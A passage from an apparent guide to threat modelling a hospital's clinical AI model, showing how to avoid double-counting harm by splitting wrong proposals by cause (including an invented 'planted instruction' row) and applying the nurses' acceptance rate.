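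Duplicate labels do little harm if the team keeps one row per threat and lists every label in it. Mead's process for merging threats from different people ends with a check for redundancy, and the hospital's should too. Two rows probably describe the same threat if the same control would fix both and the same measure would show that the fix worked.

Counting the same patients twice is a more serious error. With the earlier figures, the model makes 5,000 wrong proposals a year and nurses accept 3,000 of them. If the team records 3,000 wrong decisions under "omitted symptom" and the same 3,000 under "hurried acceptance", it will report twice the real harm. A wrong proposal and a nurse's acceptance are two steps towards one wrong decision, so the team should multiply the number of wrong proposals by the rate at which nurses accept them.

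To do this, the team can divide the wrong proposals by cause and apply the acceptance rate to each row (the split is invented):

| Cause of the wrong proposal | Wrong proposals a year | Accepted at 60% | Accepted at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted symptom | 4,000 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Model update | 700 | 420 | 350 |
| Corrupted guideline | 250 | 150 | 125 |
| Planted instruction | 50 | 30 | 25 |
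| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |

Hurried acceptance has no separate row because, as in the attack tree, it affects every path. Lowering the acceptance rate from 60% to 50% would prevent 500 wrong decisions, while stopping every model update, corrupted guideline and planted instruction would prevent 600. Slightly different figures could reverse that order, so the hospital should measure the causes before deciding where to spend its money.
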